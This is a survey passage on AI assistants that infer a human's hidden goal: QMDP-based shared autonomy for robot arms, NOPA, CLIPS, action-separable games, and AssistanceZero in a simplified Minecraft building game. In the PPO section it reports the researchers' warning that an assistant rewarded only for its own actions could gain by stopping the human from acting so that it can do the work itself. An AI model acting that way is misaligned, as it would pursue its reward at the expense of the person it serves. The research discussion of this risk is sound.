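*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) used QMDP to help people pick up objects with a robot arm they steered by joystick. The possible goals were the objects on the table. Many earlier systems predicted a single goal and gave little help until they were confident of it. QMDP can help sooner if some movement is useful for several goals.

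Suppose moving forward brings the hand one second closer to both a cup and a canteen, while moving left brings it one second closer to the cup and one second farther from the canteen. If p is the probability that the user wants the cup, moving forward saves one second whatever p is. Moving left saves 2p − 1 seconds on average, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 0.6 when p is 0.8. So the arm moves forward at once and turns left only as the user's intention becomes clearer.

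The arm's position is continuous, so the planner can't list the states and solve an MDP for each object. Javdani and colleagues instead assume that the user will let go of the joystick and the robot will finish the task alone. With a simple cost based on the distance to the object, a formula then gives each Q_θ directly. When an object allows many grasps, the planner uses the one with the lowest cost.

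To infer the goal, the system uses a human model much like the Boltzmann-rational one, in which a sequence of inputs becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. The model assumes that the user ignores the robot's help. The system counts only her joystick inputs as evidence, not the movement of the arm. Otherwise the robot's own movement towards the cup would count as evidence that she wanted it.

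Javdani and colleagues argue that a user like this makes information gathering unnecessary. The robot needs to know her goal only when the best movement depends on it, and in that case her inputs will also differ by goal, so the robot can infer the goal from them. A robot that gathered information deliberately would have to move the arm to wherever her inputs would reveal the most about her goal, which she would probably find frustrating.

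Ten people with experience in robotics tried the system on a canteen, a block and a cup. Compared with a system that predicted one goal and blended its help with the user's input, QMDP let them finish faster (p = 0.006) and with less joystick movement (p = 0.021). But they tended to prefer blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer QMDP), though this preference was not statistically significant. They felt significantly more in control with blending, and one complained that the QMDP system seemed to have "a mind of its own".

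Users did prefer QMDP to blending on a harder task. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) had 23 able-bodied people position a fork over one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so users had to keep switching modes. Blending was active for only 31 per cent of the time on average, and it took 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence it needed to start. QMDP led to more successful attempts than either blending or unaided control. The program updated its help 50 times a second.

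The 2017 paper also tested a robot that worked beside a person wrapping gifts. With QMDP, people spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot, but the results for total time were mixed. A system that waits until it can predict one goal can then use a better motion planner and make up the lost time.

Both joystick studies had only three possible goals. They show that QMDP can act quickly in a continuous world, but not that it can handle many goals.

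### Household tasks with hundreds of goals

In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built a simulated home assistant that faces a larger set of possible goals. A main agent, controlled by a program or a person, does one of five kinds of chore. The assistant sees everything that happens but doesn't know the goal. For loading the dishwasher, the goal can be any selection of three to seven items from four types, so there are 315 possible goals. Stocking the fridge adds another 315, and the other three chores add 31, for a total of 661.

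NOPA avoids solving a problem for every goal by using a neural network to suggest likely ones:

1. The network compares the current state of the home with its starting state and proposes 20 goals.
2. For each goal, a tree search predicts the main agent's next 15 steps.
3. When the main agent does something that isn't in a predicted plan, the assistant discards that plan and its goal.
4. When no plans are left, or after 15 steps, the network proposes 20 new goals.

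Unlike a goal that drops out of POMCP's sampled belief, a discarded goal can return if the network proposes it again.

The assistant then looks for a useful subgoal, such as getting a plate onto the table. Let p be the share of the remaining plans and goals that include the subgoal, L_M the number of steps the main agent would need to reach it, and L_H the number the assistant would need. With the weights Puig and colleagues used, the score is

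p × max(L_M − L_H, 0) − L_H − a penalty for disturbing the home

If the main agent needs 40 steps and the assistant needs 10, the score before the penalty is 30p − 10. Doing nothing scores 0, so the assistant fetches the plate only if p is above one third. If it doesn't know which table the plate should go on, it can hand the plate to the main agent. The penalty gives the assistant a reason to put back objects that turn out not to be needed.

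Like QMDP, this rule weighs each action by the current belief and ignores what the assistant might learn. But NOPA waits because no subgoal is likely enough to justify the effort, whereas a QMDP assistant waits because it plans as if it will soon know the goal.

Puig and colleagues tested NOPA on 100 tasks in two apartments that it had not seen in training. They measured speedup, the time the main agent needs alone divided by the time needed with help, minus 1. An assistant that knew the goal achieved 1.29, so it cut the time by 56 per cent. NOPA achieved the highest speedup of the methods that had to infer the goal. One of the other methods used the same network but always planned for the most probable goal. NOPA's lead over it was wider when they trained the network on 300 examples instead of 6,000, so considering several goals helped most when the predictions were poor.

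The ranking was the same when ten people controlled the main agent. But with only 40 trials across four conditions, small differences between human and simulated partners would have been hard to detect.

### Combining actions with instructions

People can also say what they want, though often incompletely. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that uses both a human's actions and her instructions to update a single belief about her goal. In the main test game, the human wants one of four gems, which may be behind locked doors. She might ask for a red key when there are three, and the assistant has to work out which one she means from where she is going.

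CLIPS models the human as making a plan for both players, carrying out her own part and sometimes mentioning a few of the assistant's steps. A language model estimates how likely she would be to describe those steps in particular words. The assistant combines this estimate with the probability of her actions and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. In the gem game it considers all 528 combinations of four goals, four sets of action costs and 33 levels of rationality. Like the robot arm, it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence. If it did, it might conclude from having stood still that she wanted a gem she could reach without help.

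On 30 problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both instructions and actions, compared with 0.55 with instructions alone and 0.31 with actions alone.

CLIPS then chooses actions by QMDP. Tan and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule, where the assistant draws one goal at random from its belief and follows the best plan for it. They also compared keeping the belief fixed after the instruction with updating it as the human kept acting. In the table, precision is the share of the assistant's choices that were right, and recall is the share of the right choices it made. Plan length and human cost are relative to QMDP with a fixed belief.

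| Game | Assistant | Precision | Recall | Plan length | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gems | QMDP, fixed belief | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gems | QMDP, updated belief | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gems | Sampled goal | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Household | QMDP, fixed belief | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Household | QMDP, updated belief | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Household | Sampled goal | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.22 | 1.33 |

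One of the gem problems shows why averaging over goals works better than sampling one. The human asks the assistant to unlock a red door, and there are two red doors. One is on the fastest route to the blue gem, the likelier goal, but opening it makes the green gem unreachable. The other leads to both gems. QMDP picks the door that leads to both, because the first door has a very low value if the human wants the green gem. The assistant that samples a goal opens the riskier door 66 per cent of the time. Sampling did better on one problem, where CLIPS had inferred the wrong goal. QMDP followed that inference and did the wrong thing, while the sampling assistant sometimes picked the right goal by chance.

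Updating the belief made little difference to CLIPS in the gem game, where the instruction had usually made the goal clear already. In the household game, the average plan became longer, which Tan and colleagues attribute to one problem in which the assistant and the simulated human got stuck reacting to each other.

Updating mattered far more for an assistant that saw only actions. In the gem game, updating raised its recall from 0.40 to 0.90, and its plans went from 68 per cent longer than those of CLIPS to 15 per cent longer. This is good evidence that a human's actions can supply the information that QMDP never plans to gather. But the human was simulated by a program that followed a plan for both players, so the simulated human behaved much as the assistant expected. People judged the gem problems but did not play them with the assistant.

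Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant should sometimes ask a question, and that this would require planning over future beliefs. CLIPS also evaluates every possible goal, which works for the four to twelve goals in these problems but would not work for many more.

### When one action reveals the goal

QMDP's assumption is correct in the games that Lazarski and Fisac identify, where the human's next action reveals her goal. After she moves, the assistant picks the reply with the best average value, using the values that a team would earn if both players knew the goal. The result depends on how the assistant interprets her action, and they derive an interpretation from four levels of reasoning:

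- H0 is a human who acts as if alone and is Boltzmann-rational.
- R1 is an assistant that believes it is working with H0. It updates its belief accordingly and usually gives the best reply, with some noise.
- H2 is a human who anticipates R1's replies and chooses her action with them in mind.
- R3 is an assistant that believes it is working with H2 and always gives the best reply.

In the block-building game mentioned earlier, two blocks are already stacked and each player adds one more. The two possible shapes are wide and tall. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

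Suppose the assistant gives the wide shape a prior probability of 0.2. After R1 sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape is at most 0.33, by the inference ceiling 2b/(1 + b) from the first section. R1 still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so its best reply is to put a block on top, which completes the wrong shape.

H2 reasons about how R1 will reply. If R1's noise parameter is 1 (it works like the human's β), R1 follows a block at the side with another at the side 34 per cent of the time. After a block on top, it is certain of the tall shape and makes a mistake only 12 per cent of the time. H2's expected rewards are then:

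| Her action | She wants the wide shape | She wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

H2 therefore places her block at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. Someone building the tall shape alone would have no preference, but putting a block on top makes R1 more likely to reply correctly. R3 knows this, so it takes a block at the side as a sign of the wide shape. How far its belief rises depends on how reliably she follows the pattern. Applying Lazarski and Fisac's formulas by hand, with a prior of 0.2, gives these beliefs in the wide shape after a block at the side:

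| Human's β | R1 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| No mistakes | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Lazarski and Fisac computed curves of this kind for a range of priors and noise levels, but did not test the method with people. In these curves, R1's belief levels off at the ceiling while R3's continues towards certainty.

The pattern depends on R1 making mistakes. If R1 always gave its best reply, it would finish the tall shape whatever H2 did, and H2 would have no reason to prefer either action. At a noise parameter of 10, R1 makes so few mistakes that a human who wants the tall shape gains only 0.0025 by choosing the top. To choose it 20 times as often as the side, she would need a β of almost 1,200. A perfectly rational human would act on even this difference, but a real person would not notice it. Since R1 exists only in the assistant's reasoning, the designer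 can set its noise to a more useful level.

### The proof for action-separable games

Lazarski and Fisac call a game action-separable, at a given state and belief, if it meets two conditions when the players are perfectly rational:

- Every goal has its own best actions for H2, and no action is best for two goals.
- Signalling is free. After any of these actions, the team can still earn as much as it would have if the assistant had known the goal from the start.

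The block-building game meets both conditions once the first two blocks are in place. The human's action reveals the shape, and the assistant can then complete it for the maximum reward of 2.

R3 and H2 are optimal in such games because the first condition makes R3 certain of the goal after one action, and the second ensures that the pair then earns as much as a fully informed team. No pair of policies can earn more than that, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. There is therefore no need to compute H4 or R5 after the first round of best responses, from R1 to H2 and from H2 to R3.

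Once the known-goal values are available, checking the conditions and finding the signals takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. If the game fails either condition, the algorithm reports this and returns no policy.

### How common such games are

Action-separable games are probably rare among games with many goals. Since no two goals can share a signal, the human must have at least as many actions as there are goals. A kitchen game in which the human has four actions can be action-separable with at most four recipes, and the dishwasher task would need 315 different first actions.

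Signaling also often means giving up some reward. In the office-supplies example from the first section, a human with θ = 0.49 gave up 0.02 to show that she was nearly indifferent. That game fails the second condition, and it also fails the first because it has infinitely many goals and only three opening actions.

Even the block-building game is not action-separable from the beginning, because the first block is the same for both shapes and doesn't show which one is the goal. This does no harm, since either placement of the second block suits both shapes, but the theorem applies only from the third block onwards.

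The assistant also needs a human who reasons like H2. Suppose that people want the wide shape 20 per cent of the time and build as if alone. R1 without noise always produces the tall shape, so it is right 80 per cent of the time. R3 is right whenever they want the wide shape but only half the time when they want the tall one, so it is right 60 per cent of the time overall. With people who reason like H2, R3 is always right and R1 is still right 80 per cent of the time. R3 is therefore the better choice only if more than half of its users follow the convention. Lazarski and Fisac argue for R3 because it gives people more control. Someone who knows the convention can get either shape from R3 but only the tall one from R1.

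Many larger games may contain moments that meet the conditions, such as a choice between two doors or two tables. A natural extension would let one action rule out some goals without identifying the right one, but Lazarski and Fisac leave this for future work. With four actions per turn, even a perfect code would need five turns to identify one of 315 goals. In the Minecraft game it would need more than 90 turns, and the assistant would have to start helping long before the code was complete.

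## Learning to plan with neural networks: AssistanceZero

The goal-inference methods in the previous section evaluate possible goals one by one, so they can consider a few hundred at most. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict the human's goal from what has happened so far. The network learns what goals usually look like and predicts the parts that the human hasn't yet revealed, without listing the possible goals. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses these predictions in a tree search.

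### The building game

Minecraft is a video game in which players build things out of cubic blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a simplified version that runs about 100 times as fast as the original. Its world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid of 1,100 locations, each containing one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see the blueprint of the house she wants. On every turn, each player can wait, move one step in any of six directions, place a block or break one. The game ends when the house is finished or after 1,500 turns.

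There are 11,000 actions for placing any of ten block types in any location, 1,100 for breaking a block, and seven for moving and waiting, for a total of about 12,000. The published figure of over 20,000 appears to include another 11,000 actions for giving a block to the other player. Those actions are part of a version with limited supplies, but in the version used for the experiments, both players have unlimited blocks. Most actions are impossible on any given turn because a player can reach only nearby locations and can't break air.

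The reward depends on d(s, θ), the smallest number of block changes that would turn the current world s into the target house θ:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

Here s′ is the world after both players have acted. A correct change adds 1 to the reward and an incorrect one subtracts 1. (The paper's formula has the two terms reversed, but its text makes the intended sign clear.) This game rewards every correct block, unlike the cooking games, which reward only a finished dish. Only the training program uses the reward; the assistant doesn't observe it while playing, because it could otherwise discover the house by trial and error.

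### What the figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ counts

Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at about 10⁴⁰⁰ but don't explain how they arrived at it. Their appendix limits a house to 9 × 8 × 8, or 576, locations. With ten block types for each location, there are 10⁵⁷⁶ ways to fill that space, so 10⁴⁰⁰ is well below the maximum. Both are counts of structures that could be goals, nearly all of which would look like random heaps of blocks.

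The number of houses used in training is far smaller. They come from a dataset of 2,586 houses that Gray and colleagues collected for *CraftAssist* (2019) by asking people to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some that were too large and split the dataset into training and test sets, but they don't report the size of either. Identifying one of 2,586 houses takes about 11 bits of information, compared with about 1,330 bits for one of 10⁴⁰⁰ structures.

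The larger number is still relevant because the test houses are not in the training set, so the assistant can't work out which known house the human is building. But the assistant can help only because houses have regularities. Walls tend to be flat and made of one material, and roofs tend to be symmetrical. If every structure were equally likely, half a wall would provide no information about the other half, and no assistant could predict where the next block belonged. The experiments therefore test whether a network can learn the regularities of one kind of goal and apply them to new examples.

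### Why PPO learns to do almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO is model-free, meaning it doesn't predict what will happen next. It plays many games with its current policy, then raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The human in these games was a fixed model that imitated recorded players.

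PPO easily learns to build a house when it can see the blueprint, but not when the blueprint is hidden. If a block has probability p of being right, the expected reward for placing it is 2p − 1, so placing it is worthwhile only if p is above one half. An untrained assistant is almost always wrong, so it learns early in training to avoid negative rewards by building little or nothing.

Noise in the reward makes it hard to recover. Suppose the assistant has learned to place a certain kind of block correctly 60 per cent of the time, earning 1 for each correct placement and −1 for each mistake. Its average gain is 0.2 per attempt, but distinguishing that from zero by two standard errors takes about 96 attempts. The reward PPO learns from is also shared, so it varies with the human's work. If her work adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, about 500 attempts are needed.

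Laidlaw and colleagues made several changes to help PPO. They removed the network's memory of earlier turns, rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, and added a training signal that encouraged it to place the right type of block. They tested each assistant on 1,000 games with new houses:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's block changes | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
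| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Also rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Also with the block-placing signal | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |

An assistant rewarded only for its own actions no longer shares a reward with the human. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain by preventing the human from acting so that it can do the work itself. The best PPO assistant was trained with this reward, so it was not trained on the original assistance game.

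The appendix lists 21 combinations of these and other changes, and the assistant built more than 1 per cent of the house in only two of them. Its lowest share was −14.4 per cent, which is possible because incorrect changes count against it. One setting that scored 3.5 per cent in the main comparison seems to appear in the appendix with a score of 0.0. If the settings are the same, separate training runs can differ by more than the reported margins of error.

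### What the network predicts

Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO had to use one noisy signal to learn both what the house looks like and what to do about it. AssistanceZero learns these separately. It extends AlphaZero, which combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go.

In chess, the rules determine which position follows each move. In an assistance game, the next state also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on her goal. AssistanceZero's network predicts both. It processes the history of the game and has four outputs:

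- The policy output gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value output estimates the discounted reward still to come.
- The goal output gives, for each of the 1,100 locations, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- The human-action output gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

The goal output replaces explicit use of Bayes' rule. Training uses the true house to adjust the network so that the true blocks become more probable given the history. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the truth. On average, this error is smallest when the predictions equal the true conditional probabilities. A perfectly trained network would therefore give each location the same probabilities as Bayes' rule, for the human model and the houses used in training. These predictions take 11,000 numbers,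 whereas a full belief over 10⁴⁰⁰ goals would take 10⁴⁰⁰.

### How the search uses the predictions

Before each of the assistant's actions, the program runs a number of simulations from the current position:

1. Pick the assistant's action with the highest score (defined below).
2. Draw the human's action at random from the network's predictions.
3. Work out the next state from the rules of the game, and estimate the reward from the goal output.
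4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history that isn't yet in the tree.
5. Run the network on that new history and use its value output as an estimate of the rest of the game.
6. Update the average return of every action along the path.

The score of an action a after history h is

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Q is the average return so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and π is the policy output. N(h) is the number of simulations that have chosen an action at h, and N(h, a) is the number that chose action a. The constant c is set to 1. If no simulation has tried an action, its Q is the average return of the others.

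Suppose 81 simulations have passed through a position. One action has an average return (Q) of 0.7, a policy probability of 0.3 and 26 visits, so it scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 9/27 = 0.8. A second action has no visits and a policy probability of 0.05. If its Q is set to 0.5, it scores 0.5 + 0.05 × 9 = 0.95, and the search tries it next. A third untried action with the same Q and a policy probability of 0.001 scores only 0.509. The search runs only 100 simulations, so it has to ignore nearly all of the actions, and the network's policy lets it do so. POMCP, the sampling planner described earlier, tries every action at least once before repeating any.

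Laidlaw and colleagues also split each choice into two steps. The search first picks a type of action, such as placing a block or moving up, and then, if necessary, the location and block type.

The estimated reward is an average over the predicted goals. If the goal output gives a probability of 0.7 to stone in some location and 0.3 to air, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The search estimates rewards for the assistant's actions using the goal predictions from before the turn, but for the human's actions it uses the predictions from after her action, because what she does is evidence about the house. A block that looked unlikely becomes much more likely to be correct once she has placed it.

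Because the network makes new goal predictions for every simulated history, the search can take into account what the assistant would learn. Unlike a QMDP planner, AssistanceZero can estimate how much clearer the roof design will be after the human places two more blocks, and value waiting accordingly. How well this works depends on how accurate the network's predictions are for simulated histories.

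### The five terms of the training loss

AssistanceZero alternates between playing games and training the network on them. The training program adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of five terms:

| What the term penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|
| Difference between the policy output and the policy found by the search | 1 |
| Squared error of the value output against the reward that followed | 0.01 |
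| Low probability for the true house | 3 |
| Difference between the current goal predictions and those made when the turn was played | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| Low probability for the action the human actually took | 1 |

The first two terms are the same as in AlphaZero. The search usually finds a better policy than the network's own, so training the policy output to match the search's policy gives the next search a better starting policy. The third and fifth terms train the two new outputs.

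Laidlaw and colleagues added the fourth term because the goal output tended to overfit to the houses it had been trained on most recently. Without this term, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25.2 to 18.1 per cent, although each figure has a margin of about 5 points. Removing the network's memory reduced the share much more clearly, to −0.6 per cent, whereas PPO had done slightly better without memory. Memory helps AssistanceZero because evidence about the house builds up over many turns and the current state doesn't preserve all of it. For example, the network's input records who last changed each block, but not the order of the changes.

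### What training and search cost

Training runs for 500 rounds, and in each round the program plays 64 turns in each of 256 parallel games. That is 8.2 million turns, or about 5,500 games of the maximum length. With 100 simulations per turn, training requires about 820 million simulations, each of which normally runs the network once. PPO trained on 4.9 million turns and did no search, so AssistanceZero used far more computation. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how the two methods compare when given equal computation.

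The network is small, with six residual blocks (the standard unit of many image-recognition networks) and two memory layers. If each residual block has the usual two convolutions, the network has about six million adjustable weights. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a game that university laboratories could afford to train on, but they do not report the total computing time.

During play, AssistanceZero runs a reduced search of 20 simulations per action, about as many as a consumer graphics card (the NVIDIA GeForce 1080 Ti) can run at Minecraft's normal speed.

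The discount factor of 0.95 also limits how far ahead the assistant needs to plan. A reward 50 turns away counts for 8 per cent of its value, and one 100 turns away for less than 1 per cent. A game can last 1,500 turns, but the assistant has almost no incentive to act for rewards more than about 100 turns away. This suits a task in which each block has its own reward, but would suit a task with a single reward at the end much less well.

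### Results with simulated humans

Paired with the same imitation-based human model with which PPO had failed, AssistanceZero built 27.0 per cent of the house. The human model made 158 block changes, 21 per cent fewer than the 200 it made alone, and the pair completed 79.8 per cent of the house, compared with 70.8 per cent when the model worked alone.

Turning off the search during play made no difference. An assistant that drew its actions directly from the policy output built 27.3 per cent of the house, again with 158 changes by the human. The network had therefore already gained the benefit of the search during training. Extra search during play cannot be why AssistanceZero beat PPO, though the extra computation in training could be. The trained assistant can also choose each action by running the network only once.

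PPO's results are some evidence that the search was important during training. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained PPO networks with an added goal output like AssistanceZero's, but none of these built more than 2.8 per cent of the house. Learning to predict the house was not enough for the large improvement, which came from an algorithm that also plans with the predictions.

Next, they compared AssistanceZero with the way developers usually train AI assistants, which starts from imitation. They built two assistants for this purpose:

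- The pretrained assistant corresponds to a code-completion tool. Laidlaw and colleagues generated 10,000 games with the human model, removed the blueprints, and trained a network to predict the human's next action. The assistant then takes the actions it expects from her, mostly when it is confident.
- The fine-tuned assistant starts from that network and learns to imitate an experienced player who acted as the assistant in nine recorded games. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the best.

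For this test they used a different human model, which combines imitation with planning and completes more of the house by itself:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's block changes | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitating assistants saved the human four or five block changes, while AssistanceZero saved her 66. But the fine-tuned assistant had only nine games to imitate, far fewer examples than developers usually use to fine-tune language models. AssistanceZero could practice as much as it needed in a simulator that scored every block. The comparison shows how much an assistant can learn from a human model based on a few recordings, but not that imitation would still fail with thousands of recordings of expert help.

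It also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but found RLHF hard to apply in this game. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a person would struggle to judge whether moving left was more helpful than moving up.

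### The study with sixteen people

*Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, reported results only with simulated humans. For the 2025 paper, sixteen people played the game. Each received a different house from the test set and built it five times, first alone for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone again, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues note on their project page that none of the assistants, including the expert, had seen the houses before. The order of the conditions varied so that practice on the same house would not favour any one of them. Participants did not know how the assistants differed.

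Participants rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The margins are 90 per cent confidence intervals:

| Assistant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

AssistanceZero thus closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the fine-tuned assistant and the expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). With sixteen participants, the size of that reduction is uncertain, but the difference in ratings between the two AI assistants is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

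Some of AssistanceZero's most useful behaviour appeared without anyone programming it. In one game, the human outlined the foundation and the assistant dug out the area inside. In another, it continued a roof the human had started, which left her free to work elsewhere. In a third, it had built the stone walls one block too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it helped her remove the rest. Participants were impressed by how it learned from such corrections.

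In this game, breaking a block is strong evidence that the block is wrong, because a human who knows the design almost never removes a correct one. Houses usually have walls of uniform height, so removing one block from the top row suggests that the rest of the row may be wrong too. The assistant can learn from this even if the human doesn't mean it as a message, since she would remove the block even if she were alone.

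*Introducing BlockAssist* presents a Minecraft assistant from Gensyn, a company that runs a shared computing network. The assistant follows the AssistanceZero setup but trains on recordings of its own users, with the model updated after they finish a game. Gensyn calls it an early demo and reports no measurements of how much it helps.

### What AssistanceZero gives up

AssistanceZero looks for a best response to a fixed human model, so it cannot find conventions that would require both players to change. In the human model used for the final assistant, the human plans as if the assistant will do nothing. She may reproduce teaching by the recorded players, but she won't work out new ways to inform the assistant. In the cooking games, missing such conventions reduced successes by up to half. The size of the loss in the Minecraft game is unknown because nobody can compute the best pair of policies.

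The goal output also discards information about how blocks depend on each other. Suppose the human wants a wall made entirely of stone or entirely of wood, with equal probability. The network should predict stone with probability one half for each block, but these separate predictions don't record that the blocks must match. For two adjacent blocks, multiplying the predictions gives a probability of one quarter that the left block is stone and the right block is wood, which is impossible.

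Predicting each block separately is less of a problem in the Minecraft game because the reward adds up block by block. Suppose two blocks in a wall are each stone with probability one half. An assistant that places stone in both positions gets one right on average, whether or not the types have to match. Once the human places a stone block, the network updates its predictions and can raise the probability of stone everywhere else. The problem would be more serious if only a finished wall earned a reward. If the types had to match, two stone blocks would succeed with probability one half, but the separate predictions would imply one quarter. The cooking game would therefore need a different kind of goal output.

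AssistanceZero also lacks a guarantee like the error bound for point-based planners. Running more simulations would not provide one, because the search chooses actions based on the future that the network predicts. For example, if the network wrongly predicts a flat roof, a longer search will produce a better plan for building that roof.

The experiments don't show how close the assistant comes to the best response either. Laidlaw and colleagues report no score for an assistant that already knows the house. Puig and colleagues used this kind of upper limit for their household tasks. The expert's rating of 4.0 shows that better help is possible in this game, but the expert also lacked the blueprint and may have been far from optimal.

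### Whether the human needs to consider the assistant's belief

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the human has an optimal policy that depends only on the state and her goal, which goes further than the 2016 theorem. Lazarski and Fisac write that the optimal human policy generally depends on the assistant's belief as well. Which description is right depends on what the state includes.

Suppose the human wants one of four objects and presses one of two buttons on each of two turns, after which the assistant fetches an object. The players can give each object its own two-press code, such as red then blue, and always succeed. But if the state records neither the presses nor the turn number, a human who considers only the state and her goal must follow the same rule for both presses. If she never randomizes, she can distinguish only two objects and succeeds half the time. If she randomizes,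 she can succeed at most 62.5 per cent of the time. A human who also considers the assistant's belief knows which part of the code she has already sent, so she succeeds every time.

Adding a turn counter to the state solves the problem in this example and in every game with a finite number of turns, a fixed starting state and no chance events. Such a game has an optimal pair of policies that don't randomize, so the human's goal determines everything that happens, including what the assistant believes on each turn. She can therefore follow a script for her goal. With chance events, a script can be inadequate. For example, if luck decides whether she gets an early opportunity to signal, and the state doesn't record it, she has to consider the assistant's belief to know whether she still needs to signal.

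Laidlaw and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong for assistance games in general, but it can hold in a game like theirs, where blocks and movements follow fixed rules and the network's input includes the turn number. Even there, a script is optimal only if the assistant takes exactly the actions the script was written for. Real players react to what the assistant has done. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained models on their recordings, a model with memory of earlier turns predicted the players' actions better than one that used only the current state. They used the model with memory in their experiments, so their simulated humans were less restricted than the definition suggests.

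## Where the human model comes from and what its errors cost

AssistanceZero trains with a simulated human, and the goal-inference methods interpret a person's actions using a formula for how she chooses them. In both cases the designer fixes a model of the human's behaviour before planning starts, which makes planning tractable. The planner then maximizes the return with the modelled human. Better planning raises that return, but it may lower the return with the real user, whose behaviour can differ from the model.

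A bound on the human model's error also bounds the reward the assistant loses by planning with that model. Suppose that the total reward of a game lies between 0 and 1, and that on every turn the model's probability for any set of human actions is within ε of the true one. Over T turns, the chance that this difference ever affects play is at most Tε, so the predicted and actual returns of any assistant policy differ by at most Tε. The predicted return can be too high by Tε for the best response to the model and too low by Tε for the truly best policy, so the loss is at most 2Tε.

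With ε = 0.01, the loss in a two-turn game is at most 0.04. For 1,500 turns, the maximum length of the Minecraft game, the formula gives a bound of 30, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. The real loss may be far smaller, because many errors are harmless. If two blocks are both correct, it hardly matters which one the model expects her to place first. But in a long game, a small error per turn doesn't guarantee a small loss, so the designer has to test the model.

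### Four kinds of human model

A reward-maximizing model assumes that the person takes the best action for her goal. To build one, the designer needs only a way to solve the task when the goal is known, not recordings of people. The Boltzmann-rational model adds mistakes, which become rarer as β increases.

The same β can produce very different error rates in different games, because the Boltzmann rule counts every action separately. In the first kitchen example, a person with β = 2 who wanted soup had three useful actions and one useless one, and chose a useful one 96 per cent of the time. If she had 20 useful actions and 1,000 useless ones, with the same values of 1 and 0, she would choose a useful one only 13 per cent of the time. Lazarski and Fisac avoid a related distortion in their block-building game by counting placements that lead to equivalent structures as one action.

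Behaviour cloning instead trains a network on recordings to predict what people do in each situation, without assuming that they are trying to maximize anything. Small errors accumulate, however, because one odd move can put the simulated human in a situation that no recording contains, where her next move is likely to be even odder.

The fourth kind, piKL, combines imitation with planning. Jacob, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022). The simulated human runs a tree search for rewarding actions, weighted towards those to which the cloned model assigns high probability. The search scores actions with the same formula as AssistanceZero's, except that the probabilities come from the cloned model. A larger value of the constant c, which AssistanceZero sets to 1, keeps the simulated human's actions closer to those in the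 recordings.

Suppose the cloned model gives a useless action a probability of 80 per cent and a useful one 20 per cent, and their rescaled returns are 0 and 1. Out of 100 simulations, the search will run about 93 on the useful action if c is 1, 45 if c is 10, and 26 if c is 30. In effect, the search roughly maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from the cloned policy.

### Eight models of a Minecraft player

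Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models in their building game. They trained two to maximize reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. PPO training also included a bonus for varied actions, which made that model approximately Boltzmann-rational.

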